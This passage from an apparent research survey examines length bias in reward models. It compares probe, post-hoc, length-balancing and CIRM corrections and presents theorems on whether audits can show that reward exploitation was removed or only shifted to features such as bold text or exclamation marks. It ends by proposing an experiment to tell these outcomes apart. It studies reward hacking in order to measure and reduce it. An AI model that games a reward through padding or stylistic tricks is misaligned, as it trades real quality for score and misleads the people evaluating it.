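DeBERTa does no better than guessing when the two solutions have similar lengths, so its 83.7% reflects a bias toward the longer solution rather than the correct one. The four newer models have the opposite bias, toward the shorter solution. On at least a quarter of the problems, the Allen Institute's model ranked the correct solution first at ordinary length but ranked the wrong one first when the correct solution was longer. None of the four ranked the wrong solution first most of the time.

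A reader might fairly mark down 477 words of school arithmetic, and the small model that wrote the long versions may have muddled some of them. But a padded correct solution is still more useful than a wrong one. The study attributes the problem to the training data, which the newer models' developers had curated to remove a preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the study compared different models rather than one model trained with and without the curation.

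The reversal also seems to depend on the kind of prompt. On RewardBench 2, a broader test, the same four models' scores still correlated positively with length (0.27 to 0.47). Qwen3-8B's chat answers also got longer under a Skywork-V2 reward model. These reward models therefore do not yet favor brevity in general, but another length correction could push them further in that direction.

The study's own correction works inside the reward model. Before producing a score, the model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, its hidden state. The researchers averaged the hidden states of long correct solutions, subtracted the average for those of ordinary length, and scaled the difference to a direction p of length 1. They then replaced each hidden state h with

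h − α × (p · h) × p

where p · h measures how far h extends in the direction p. With α at 1, nothing in that direction reaches the score. The method does not need to know whether the model likes or dislikes length, so it lowered DeBERTa's accuracy on long solutions to the level of guessing and raised that of the newer models. Accuracy at ordinary length changed by less than one point in the four newer models.

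### Correlations across prompts and within them

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) correct the scores after the reward model has produced them. They fit a smooth curve to the average score at each length across a large batch of answers, then subtract the curve's value at each answer's length from its score. The method needs no training and can process 300,000 answers in 30 seconds on one processor. It assumes that true quality is, on average, unrelated to length.

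The curve mixes answers to different prompts, which can make it far too steep. In this invented example, one prompt is a simple question and the other asks for an explanation. For simplicity, the correction uses a straight line.

| Prompt | Words | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100 | 1.0 | −0.9 |
| Simple question | 200 | 2.0 | −1.8 |
| Explanation | 400 | 7.0 | −0.6 |
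| Explanation | 500 | 8.0 | −1.5 |

The line that best fits all four original scores rises by 1.9 points per 100 words. Subtracting it removes the correlation between score and length across the four answers. But within each prompt, an extra 100 words added only one point. The rest of the slope arose because the second prompt had both longer answers and higher scores. The correction therefore turns the longer answer's 1.0-point lead on each prompt into a 0.9-point deficit.

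Best-of-N would have picked the longer answer both times before the correction and would pick the shorter one both times after it. Best-of-N and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is what matters for them. Researchers calculate it for each prompt's answers and then average over prompts.

### Picking the best of 64 answers

Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections on the same five reward models. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 answers to each prompt, and they used each reward model to select one answer before correction and one after. They fitted the corrections on one set of prompts and tested them on a separate set of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and 807 GSM8K problems.

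On AlpacaEval, the post-hoc correction almost eliminated length bias as measured by the pooled correlation, whose average size fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The next table gives the within-prompt correlations and the length-controlled win rates of the corrected model's choices against the uncorrected model's, where 50% means no difference.

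| Reward model | Uncorrected | Post-hoc | Probe | Wins, post-hoc | Wins, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |

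The figures 0.103 and 0.116 are averages of absolute values. The signed average went from +0.08 to −0.10, so a mild preference for longer answers became a slightly stronger preference for shorter ones, much as in the invented example.

The post-hoc correction did work as intended on DeBERTa, the oldest model and the one with the strongest preference for length. Huang and colleagues had also found that more biased models gained more from their method, which raised RewardBench accuracy by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models available by August 2024. RewardBench compares answers to the same prompt, so a pooled curve can help there when the bias is strong. In newer models, whose developers have already reduced the bias, more of the pooled correlation probably comes from differences between prompts, and subtracting all of it overcorrects.

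The reversal did less damage than one might expect from the correlations. The post-hoc win rate was significantly below 50% for two reward models and significantly above it for two others, and the difference was always less than two points. Skywork's smallest model had by far the strongest reversal, yet its choices improved slightly. Length-controlled win rates can shift with answer length alone, so differences this small are hard to interpret.

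GSM8K has answers that a program can check. The table gives the share of chosen solutions that were correct, with the within-prompt correlation in brackets.

| Reward model | Uncorrected | Post-hoc | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8% (+0.297) | 32.3% (+0.015) | 36.4% (−0.005) |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 68.3% (+0.022) | 68.3% (+0.112) | 68.5% (−0.007) |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 71.9% (−0.005) | 71.3% (+0.134) | 71.9% (−0.008) |
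| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 65.8% (−0.024) | 66.2% (+0.074) | 65.7% (−0.013) |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 71.5% (+0.030) | 67.9% (+0.146) | 71.3% (+0.001) |

Here the post-hoc correction made the four newer models favour longer solutions, probably because hard problems tend to have both long solutions and low scores. This makes length look harmful across problems, so the correction adds points for it. The Allen Institute's model lost 3.6 percentage points, or about 29 problems, while the others changed by 0.6 points or less. The same method can overshoot towards brevity on one set of prompts and towards length on another.

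The probe correction is the one from *One Bias After Another*, refitted for each set of prompts. For AlpacaEval, the researchers built the probe from the two longest and two shortest answers to each prompt, so it targeted differences within prompts. The correction moved the AlpacaEval correlations towards zero without changing their signs, and it improved the choices of four of the five models. On GSM8K, nearly all of the correction's average gain came from DeBERTa.

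Its win rate for the Allen Institute's model is the worst in the AlpacaEval table, even though the remaining correlation was only −0.011, so a correlation near zero does not guarantee better choices. The removed direction may have carried useful information along with length, or this model's slight preference for shorter answers may have been justified. Lamparth and Fein also led the work on the probe, so another team needs to test whether its success holds up.

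### What happens when a policy trains on the corrected reward

Training can make a policy write shorter answers, whereas best-of-64 can only choose among answers the policy already writes. One way to control length in training is to balance the preference data so that the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), a policy trained with length-balanced data averaged 125 tokens per answer, down from 198 before training. It won 25% of comparisons against the policy trained without length control and lost 45%. If the rest were ties, and each counts as half a win, its win rate was 40%.

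A judge that prefers long answers could explain some of this loss, but not why the policy wrote 37% less than it did before training. Removing a reward for length should at most stop answers from growing, so the balanced reward model must have given higher scores to the shorter answers among those the policy was writing.

Balancing can have this effect because longer answers are often better. Suppose length and quality from the earlier three-feature example have a covariance of +0.5, and quality has a weight of 1 in the reward. For the score to have no correlation with length, length needs a weight of −0.5 to offset the higher quality of longer answers. The reward model then penalizes every extra word, even though it looks neutral in the data. With β at 1, average quality after training is 0.75, compared with 1.0 if length had no weight. Average length doesn't change in this example, but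 it can fall in a real run because the policy's answers differ from those in the preference data.

According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary of the paper, balancing lowered the reward model's overall accuracy. It also more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. A two-score method like ODIN's had the same effects. Bu and colleagues instead make the correction depend on the prompt, so that length still counts where the prompt requires it. A week's meal plan could then get credit for covering all seven days, while padding the answer to a yes-or-no question would add nothing to its score. But the reward model must estimate from the prompt how much detail the user needs, and padding will still be rewarded wherever that estimate is too high.

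### One correction at four strengths

A reward that initially favours short answers can also overshoot in the other direction. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic, the network that makes PPO's forecasts, to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. They then froze the critic and used its prediction as the only reward for further training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

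Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic scored longer ones lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between score and length. When the team used the raw score as the reward, the policy exploited this bias toward short solutions and stopped reasoning.

The team corrected the score by estimating the effect of length separately for correct and incorrect solutions. Long solutions are more often wrong, so a correction that ignored correctness would also have removed that useful signal. As the correction became stronger, the change in response length went from −35% to −4%, then to +13% and +34%. Strengthening the correction therefore turned a reward for brevity into a reward for length. The runs had no KL penalty to limit drift and lasted between 87 and 257 steps, so the percentages are better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

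The drift stopped when the team replaced the continuous score with a yes-or-no reward, which is 1 if the corrected score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Once a solution has passed the threshold, changing its length does not increase its reward. On a sample of 512 solutions, this reward agreed with the true outcome 93.4% of the time. A threshold suits problems with right and wrong answers better than open-ended requests, where it would give adequate and excellent answers the same reward. Any remaining length bias could still help an answer just below the threshold.

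### When the hard comparisons become the easy ones

*RM-Bench* can reveal an overshoot if researchers look at all its scores together. In its hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on reweighted preference pairs, which, as the previous section described, reduced its accuracy on harmless requests. They designed one version to change accuracy at the three difficulty levels, and a finer one to treat five kinds of prompt separately at each level.

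| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the model's accuracy rose 14.2 points on the hard comparisons and fell 14.0 on the easy ones. This should happen if style loses influence while the model's ability to recognise correct answers stays the same. Accuracy on the normal comparisons, where neither answer has a style advantage, changed by only 1.5 points, which supports this reading.

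A length-only baseline went much further. It reversed the gap, so that the model did better on the hard comparisons than on the easy ones, and lowered its RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. Accuracy on the hard comparisons alone can be misleading, because a reward model that penalizes long answers gets them right without distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Too strong, or aimed at something useful?

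When quality falls after a correction, the correction may simply be too strong, or length may have been carrying useful content that any correction would remove. Lamparth and colleagues suggest separating the two by varying the strength. The corrected reward becomes

reward − c × (estimated effect of length)

where c runs from 0, for no correction, to 1, for the full one. The developer trains or selects with each value, keeps β fixed, and measures true quality. If some partial correction beats no correction, the full one was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing something useful, and weakening it will only reduce the damage.

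Suppose the average answer is 300 words long without a correction and 100 words long with the full correction, and its length falls linearly as the correction gets stronger. Let quality be 100 − (length − best length)² / 1,000. The table compares a best length of 220 words with one of 320.

| Strength c | Average length | Quality if 220 words is best | Quality if 320 words is best |
|---|---|---|---|
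| 0 | 300 | 93.6 | 99.6 |
| 0.25 | 250 | 99.1 | 95.1 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 99.6 | 85.6 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 95.1 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 100 | 85.6 | 51.6 |

The full correction reduces quality in both cases. In the first, half the correction would have helped, but a developer who tested only the full correction would not learn this. In the second, the uncorrected answers were already slightly too short.

*One Bias After Another* tests a range of correction strengths, though for confidence instead of length. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and recorded which version each reward model scored highest. They then correlated this preference with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. A higher correlation means the model rewards confidence more appropriately. The columns give the strength α of the probe correction.

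| Reward model | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

No single strength of correction was best for all three models. The full correction more than doubled the correlation for the first model and cut it by more than half for the other two. Half strength helped the Allen Institute's model, so the full correction was too strong for it. For Skywork's Llama model, half strength made no clear difference and full strength did harm, which suggests that its preference for confidence was already mostly useful.

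In their best-of-64 test, Lamparth and colleagues applied the post-hoc correction only at the strength that removes the pooled correlation, so the cause of the 3.6-point loss on GSM8K remains unknown. Their GRPO experiment used two penalty strengths, and neither raised factual accuracy above the level without a penalty. A weaker penalty might have helped, but they did not test one.

A sweep can mislead if the judge of quality shares the reward model's biases, or if the developer reports the best of many correction strengths without testing it on new prompts. One value of c may also be too weak for short answers and too strong for long ones if the relation between score and length is curved, as in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*.

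Averages over prompts hide a similar problem. If half the prompts need 50 words and half need 400, the correction strength with the best average quality may still cut useful content from the long answers while leaving padding in the short ones. Separate curves for the two kinds of prompt would reveal this and show whether a prompt-dependent correction, like Bu and colleagues', is worth the extra effort.

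## What would show that exploitation has gone and not moved?

Testing a corrected reward model on an audit set takes much less compute than training a policy with it, and some developers stop there. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can show what the correction will do to a policy, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. They also prove that measuring the trained policies' own answers can show this, if the measurements cover true quality and every off-target feature on the developer's list.

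### Two theorems

Let r be the reward model's score for an answer, r′ the corrected score, q the answer's true quality, and f₁, f₂ and so on its surface features, with f₁ as length. An audit score B is any number that a developer can calculate from the values of these variables on the audit set, such as accuracy on RewardBench or the correlation between score and length.

The impossibility theorem holds for every β above zero. There are four reference policies for which

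B₁ = B₂ = B₃ = B₄ for every audit score B

although training on r′ leads to removal with one of them, a mixed case with another, harmful substitution with a third and overcorrection with the last. The reward model, the correction, the audit set and the definition of quality are the same in all four cases.

The sufficiency theorem compares two policies trained from the same reference policy at the same β, one on r and the other on r′. Let ΔJ be the controlled policy's average true quality minus the uncontrolled policy's, and let Δⱼ be the same difference for feature j. These numbers identify the outcome:

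| Outcome | True quality | Listed off-target features |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | ΔJ > 0 | every Δⱼ = 0 |
| Mixed case | ΔJ > 0 | some Δⱼ ≠ 0 |
| Substitution | ΔJ ≤ 0 | some Δⱼ ≠ 0 |
| Overcorrection | ΔJ < 0 | every Δⱼ = 0 |

Lamparth and colleagues define the outcomes by these same changes, so the sufficiency theorem is true almost by definition. It is useful in practice as a list of what to measure. For example, length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena help estimate ΔJ but report no Δⱼ. The theorem also applies to DPO, because applying it requires only the two finished policies.

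### One audit set, four outcomes

The proof of the impossibility theorem again uses length, a second surface feature and quality, each with a weight of 1 in the reward. On the audit set, the three are independent. The correction subtracts length from the score and leaves the sum of the other two. The reference policies differ only in what their longer answers tend to be like. As in the earlier three-feature example, removing the reward for length changes the average of any other feature by minus its covariance with length, divided by β. With β at 1, the results are:

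| Covariance of length with second feature | Covariance of length with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Removal |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Mixed case |
| +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The correction helps if a starting model's long answers tend to ramble, but does harm if they tend to be more thorough. An audit set of other models' answers can't show which is the case.

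The second feature falls in the substitution row. Changing its covariance with length to −0.5 makes it rise by 0.5 instead, without changing any audit score. So the theorem also applies to a policy that exploits the second feature more.

Tests based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores, even with a single reference policy. If a correction halved every score, accuracy on RewardBench would stay the same, but training would behave as if β had doubled.

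### How far the theorems reach

The impossibility theorem shows that such cases exist, not that they are common, so audit scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise and optimised a policy against each. The experiment used the other reward models as stand-ins for true quality, and RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with the results of PPO. Correlations of that size would help a developer discard a bad reward model but would not be enough to tell whether a correction had moved a bias.

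There is also an exception. If the audit set consists of the reference policy's own answers and the developer knows β, the exact solution for KL-penalised training gives an estimate of what each policy would do. For each prompt,

average of a feature after training ≈ Σ (feature × exp(score / β)) / Σ exp(score / β)

where the sums run over the audit answers to that prompt. Repeating the calculation with the corrected scores gives every Δⱼ, and ΔJ too if the developer knows each answer's quality. The shares of the four baking-soda answers came from the same kind of calculation.

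The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference policy rarely produces. If a behaviour occurs in one in 10,000 answers, an audit set of 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it, yet a large enough reward could make it common. The formula also assumes that training reaches the exact solution.

Measuring true quality is the hardest requirement. In Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiment, the strongest length penalty lowered accuracy on TriviaQA but not on MMLU. They classified the result as harmful because they used TriviaQA as their measure of true quality. For open-ended answers, they recommend a judge whose criteria are independent of the reward being optimised.

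Real measurements never give an exact zero, so Lamparth and colleagues count a change only if it exceeds a noise band, for instance 1.96 standard errors. If ten independent features have not changed, this rule still has a 40% chance of flagging at least one, a risk they accept in order to miss fewer cases of substitution. In a small study the bands are wide, so a large shift can pass as no change. A claim of removal therefore needs a confidence interval that lies entirely within limits chosen in advance.

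Averages can also hide a change. If a policy used to put five list items in every answer and now puts ten in half of them and none in the rest, Δⱼ is zero.

### What 30 published works measured

Lamparth and colleagues checked 30 works on correcting biases in preference training against these requirements. None reported enough to show that exploitation had been removed. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve reported better policies but lacked the required off-target measurements. The other thirteen either did not measure the effect on a policy's quality or did not isolate it.

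A work needed only one bad setting to be placed among the five. Singhal and colleagues' length-balanced data produced a policy that won 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO on RLCD but 57% on Stack. DPO with a length penalty is included because its win rate on summaries fell from about 56% to about 45% at one value of β. With 256 responses per policy, that drop is roughly 2.5 standard errors. Lamparth and colleagues consider it significant, although the original paper does not, and the changes at other values of β and on conversations were smaller than two standard errors. Two more works are in this group only because of Lamparth and colleagues' best-of-64 tests. One of them is the probe correction, which mostly did well in those tests.

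None of the five works measured off-target features in the settings where quality fell. The losses could be due to substitution, overcorrection or, where the result comes from a single training run, chance.

Of the twelve works with gains, which include ODIN and FiMi-RM, three tracked length in the policy's answers, and one of those three also tracked refusals. No work in the survey measured how confident the policy's answers were. The results of the twelve works are compatible with removal, with a mixed case, and, if the judge missed the harm, with harmful substitution.

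One of the thirteen undetermined works adjusted a reward model for predicted verbosity and reported only its RewardBench accuracy. Another penalised sycophancy and measured how sycophantic the selected answers were, but not how good they were.

So the survey shows that evidence is missing, not that substitution is widespread. No work in the survey reported both a loss of quality and a shift in an off-target feature. Counting the 30 as either hidden failures or successes would be unjustified.

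### Does controlling several features at once help?

Penalising length might push a policy towards bold text, so a developer could correct for both length and bold text. This would remove one known route for exploitation, but the impossibility theorem would still apply, and any feature left out of the correction would still be rewarded.

Each extra correction can also remove credit for something useful. In the three-feature example, suppose length and the second surface feature each have a covariance of +0.5 with quality. With β at 1, average quality is 2.0 without correction, 1.5 after correcting for length and 1.0 after correcting for both.

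The Chatbot Arena adjustments for several style features changed a ranking, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' joint training against length, jargon and vagueness changed a reward model. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) went further and trained policies. Their method, CIRM, covers length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. It finds the neurons in a reward model whose activity correlates most strongly with each feature and fixes each neuron at its median value while the model scores answers.

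They applied CIRM to two open reward models, GRM and FsfairX. Each reward model picked the best and worst of five answers to about 60,000 prompts, and they used DPO to train a policy on the resulting pairs. For comparison, they also trained policies with two corrections for length alone: a per-character penalty and Huang and colleagues' post-hoc correction. They then counted all five features in the trained Gemma-2-9B policies' answers to the MT-Bench questions. The table gives three of these counts per answer, along with AlpacaEval win rates. A bold passage normally uses two markers.

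| Reward model and correction | Characters | Bold markers | Exclamation marks | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1,323 | 14.8 | 0.42 | 48.4% | 40.2% |
| GRM, none | 1,538 | 21.2 | 0.50 | 58.8% | 57.2% |
| GRM, length penalty | 1,194 | 18.3 | 0.66 | 61.5% | 50.0% |
| GRM, post-hoc | 1,446 | 20.0 | 0.62 | 59.9% | 55.6% |
| GRM, CIRM | 1,511 | 20.1 | 0.49 | 59.2% | 56.6% |
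| FsfairX, none | 1,612 | 18.6 | 0.24 | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 1,346 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 61.0% | 54.6% |
| FsfairX, post-hoc | 1,289 | 14.2 | 0.20 | 60.6% | 51.3% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 1,611 | 18.4 | 0.25 | 57.8% | 60.5% |

The limited search described earlier missed this experiment, which compares bold text with and without length control. The number of bold markers fell under all four length-only corrections. The number per 1,000 characters rose from 13.8 to 15.3 with GRM and the length penalty, and stayed about the same or fell slightly in the other three cases. So these policies did not generally replace length with bold text. The study did not count lists.

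Exclamation marks better fit the usual worry that exploitation shifts to other features, but only with GRM. The policy trained on length-penalised labels used about a third more of them, and the post-hoc correction raised their use by about a quarter, even though the answers got shorter. Checking the training pairs would not have revealed this, because the length penalty weakened GRM's preference for exclamation marks there. Among pairs that differed in exclamation marks, GRM preferred the answer with more of them 68% of the time without a correction and 59% with the penalty.

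The rise may also be due to chance. MT-Bench has 80 questions with two turns each, so the increase under the length penalty comes to between 13 and 26 exclamation marks, depending on whether the count covered both turns. A few enthusiastic answers could produce that, and Shinoda and colleagues report no margin of error for these counts.

Even if the rise is real, whether it counts as a mixed case or harmful substitution depends on how quality is measured. The length penalty with GRM raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.7 points, which suggests a mixed case. But it lowered the ordinary win rate by 7.2 points and the MT-Bench score from 8.01 to 7.84, which suggests harmful substitution. Length can affect both win rates.

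CIRM caused no noticeable increase in these features, but it also controlled little. With GRM, it prevented almost all the growth in paragraph breaks but only an eighth of the growth in length and a sixth of that in bold markers. With FsfairX, where it changed fewer than one neuron in a thousand, the policy's style barely changed. The corrections may also interfere with one another. On RewardBench, CIRM made both reward models slightly less accurate when the better answer had fewer paragraphs, although it should make them more accurate in those cases.

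Outside the five features, Shinoda and colleagues tested truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Three of four policies improved by 0.3 to 1.0 points, and the fourth fell by 0.3. The researchers discuss lists only in example answers, and they did not measure confidence, refusals or sycophancy.

A different approach is to teach the reward model when length matters. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*. They first showed that some reward models depend little on the question. One based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picked the preferred answer 57.9% of the time with the real questions and 58.2% of the time when the researchers replaced every question with the words "empty prompt". Always picking the longer answer would have scored 59.8%.

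Their training method compares one answer under two prompts. If a preferred answer has 120 words, the reward model has to score it higher under the original prompt than under the same prompt with a 100-word limit. It has to score a rejected answer higher when the prompt adds a length limit that the answer meets than under the original prompt. The answer is the same on both sides of each comparison, so a general preference for long answers can't decide the result.

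Cai and colleagues trained policies with this method, and Lamparth and colleagues report a gain under PPO in their survey. Cai and colleagues also tested for formatting bias, but according to the survey they tested only the reward model, so the test doesn't show whether the trained policies used more lists or bold text.

Information-theoretic methods limit how much information the score carries about an unwanted feature, so in principle they also handle nonlinear relations between score and length. The survey includes one such method, DIR, by Zhuo Li and colleagues (2026). According to Lamparth and colleagues, DIR's results on downstream tasks do not distinguish bias removal from general improvement, and they include no off-target measurements on policies.

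### A study that could tell the outcomes apart

An informative experiment needs some exploitation to remove. Without length control, the policy's answers should grow well beyond what readers find useful, so the maximum answer length must be high enough to allow this. Training should also run for well over 500 steps, since self-praise spread only late in the rubric experiments.

Researchers could start with two reference policies from different developers and one reward model. They would estimate the effect of length within prompts and subtract 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of it, as in the correction-strength sweep. Running each policy at each strength, with three values of β and two random seeds, would take 60 runs. Researchers could then compare results at the same β and at the same KL divergence.

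They would then choose the best strength for the partial correction and test it on new prompts, alongside no correction and the full correction. Running ten new seeds for each of these three conditions with each of the two reference policies would take another 60 runs. If accuracy varied between seeds as much as it did under Lamparth and colleagues' strongest penalty, using ten seeds instead of four would narrow its margin of error from about 0.12 to 0.07.

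People would compare answers without knowing which policy wrote them. One set of comparisons would use pairs whose lengths differ by less than 10%. Matching by length can pair unusually long answers from the controlled policy with unusually short ones from the other, so a second set should use ordinary answers of any length, which are what users would get and what ΔJ describes. About 780 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, if ties are rare.

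To test factual accuracy, researchers would ask the policies questions with known answers and count errors, refusals and unreadable replies separately. Raters with access to sources would also check claims in answers to ordinary prompts, where a policy can hedge or invent details.

Before training, the researchers would publish a list of off-target features and the largest change in each that they would consider harmless. Reasonable features to include are list items, bold text, exclamation marks, repeated phrases, stock caveats, stated confidence, refusals of harmless requests and agreement with mistaken users. They would report countable features both as totals and as rates per 100 tokens.

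If a feature rose, they would rewrite answers with and without it at the same length and compare the reward model's scores. This separates a feature that the policy exploits from one that merely became more common when answers got shorter. The results would support the following conclusions:

| Outcome | Human ratings and factual accuracy | Off-target features |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | At least one improves and neither gets worse | All changes stay within the limits |
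| Mixed case | At least one improves and neither gets worse | A feature rises beyond its limit and earns reward at equal length |
| Substitution | No improvement, or a loss | A feature rises beyond its limit and earns reward at equal length |
| Overcorrection | A loss | All changes stay within the limits |

These definitions are narrower than Lamparth and colleagues' because they require a feature to both rise and earn reward. If neither quality nor the features changed by more than the limits, the result would count as no effect. If ratings improved while accuracy fell, the researchers would have to say which matters more. Intervals that extend beyond the limits would leave the question open.

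If the full correction overcorrects, the results at partial strengths would show whether it was merely too strong. Different outcomes for the two reference policies would mean that the correction's success depends on where training starts, so a developer with a third model would have to test it again.

A clean result covers only the listed features. A policy that had learned to put triple spaces between words would pass every check above. To find unlisted features, the researchers could have a language model compare the two policies' answers and propose differences, then test each proposal on new prompts. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used a language model in much the same way to compare high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
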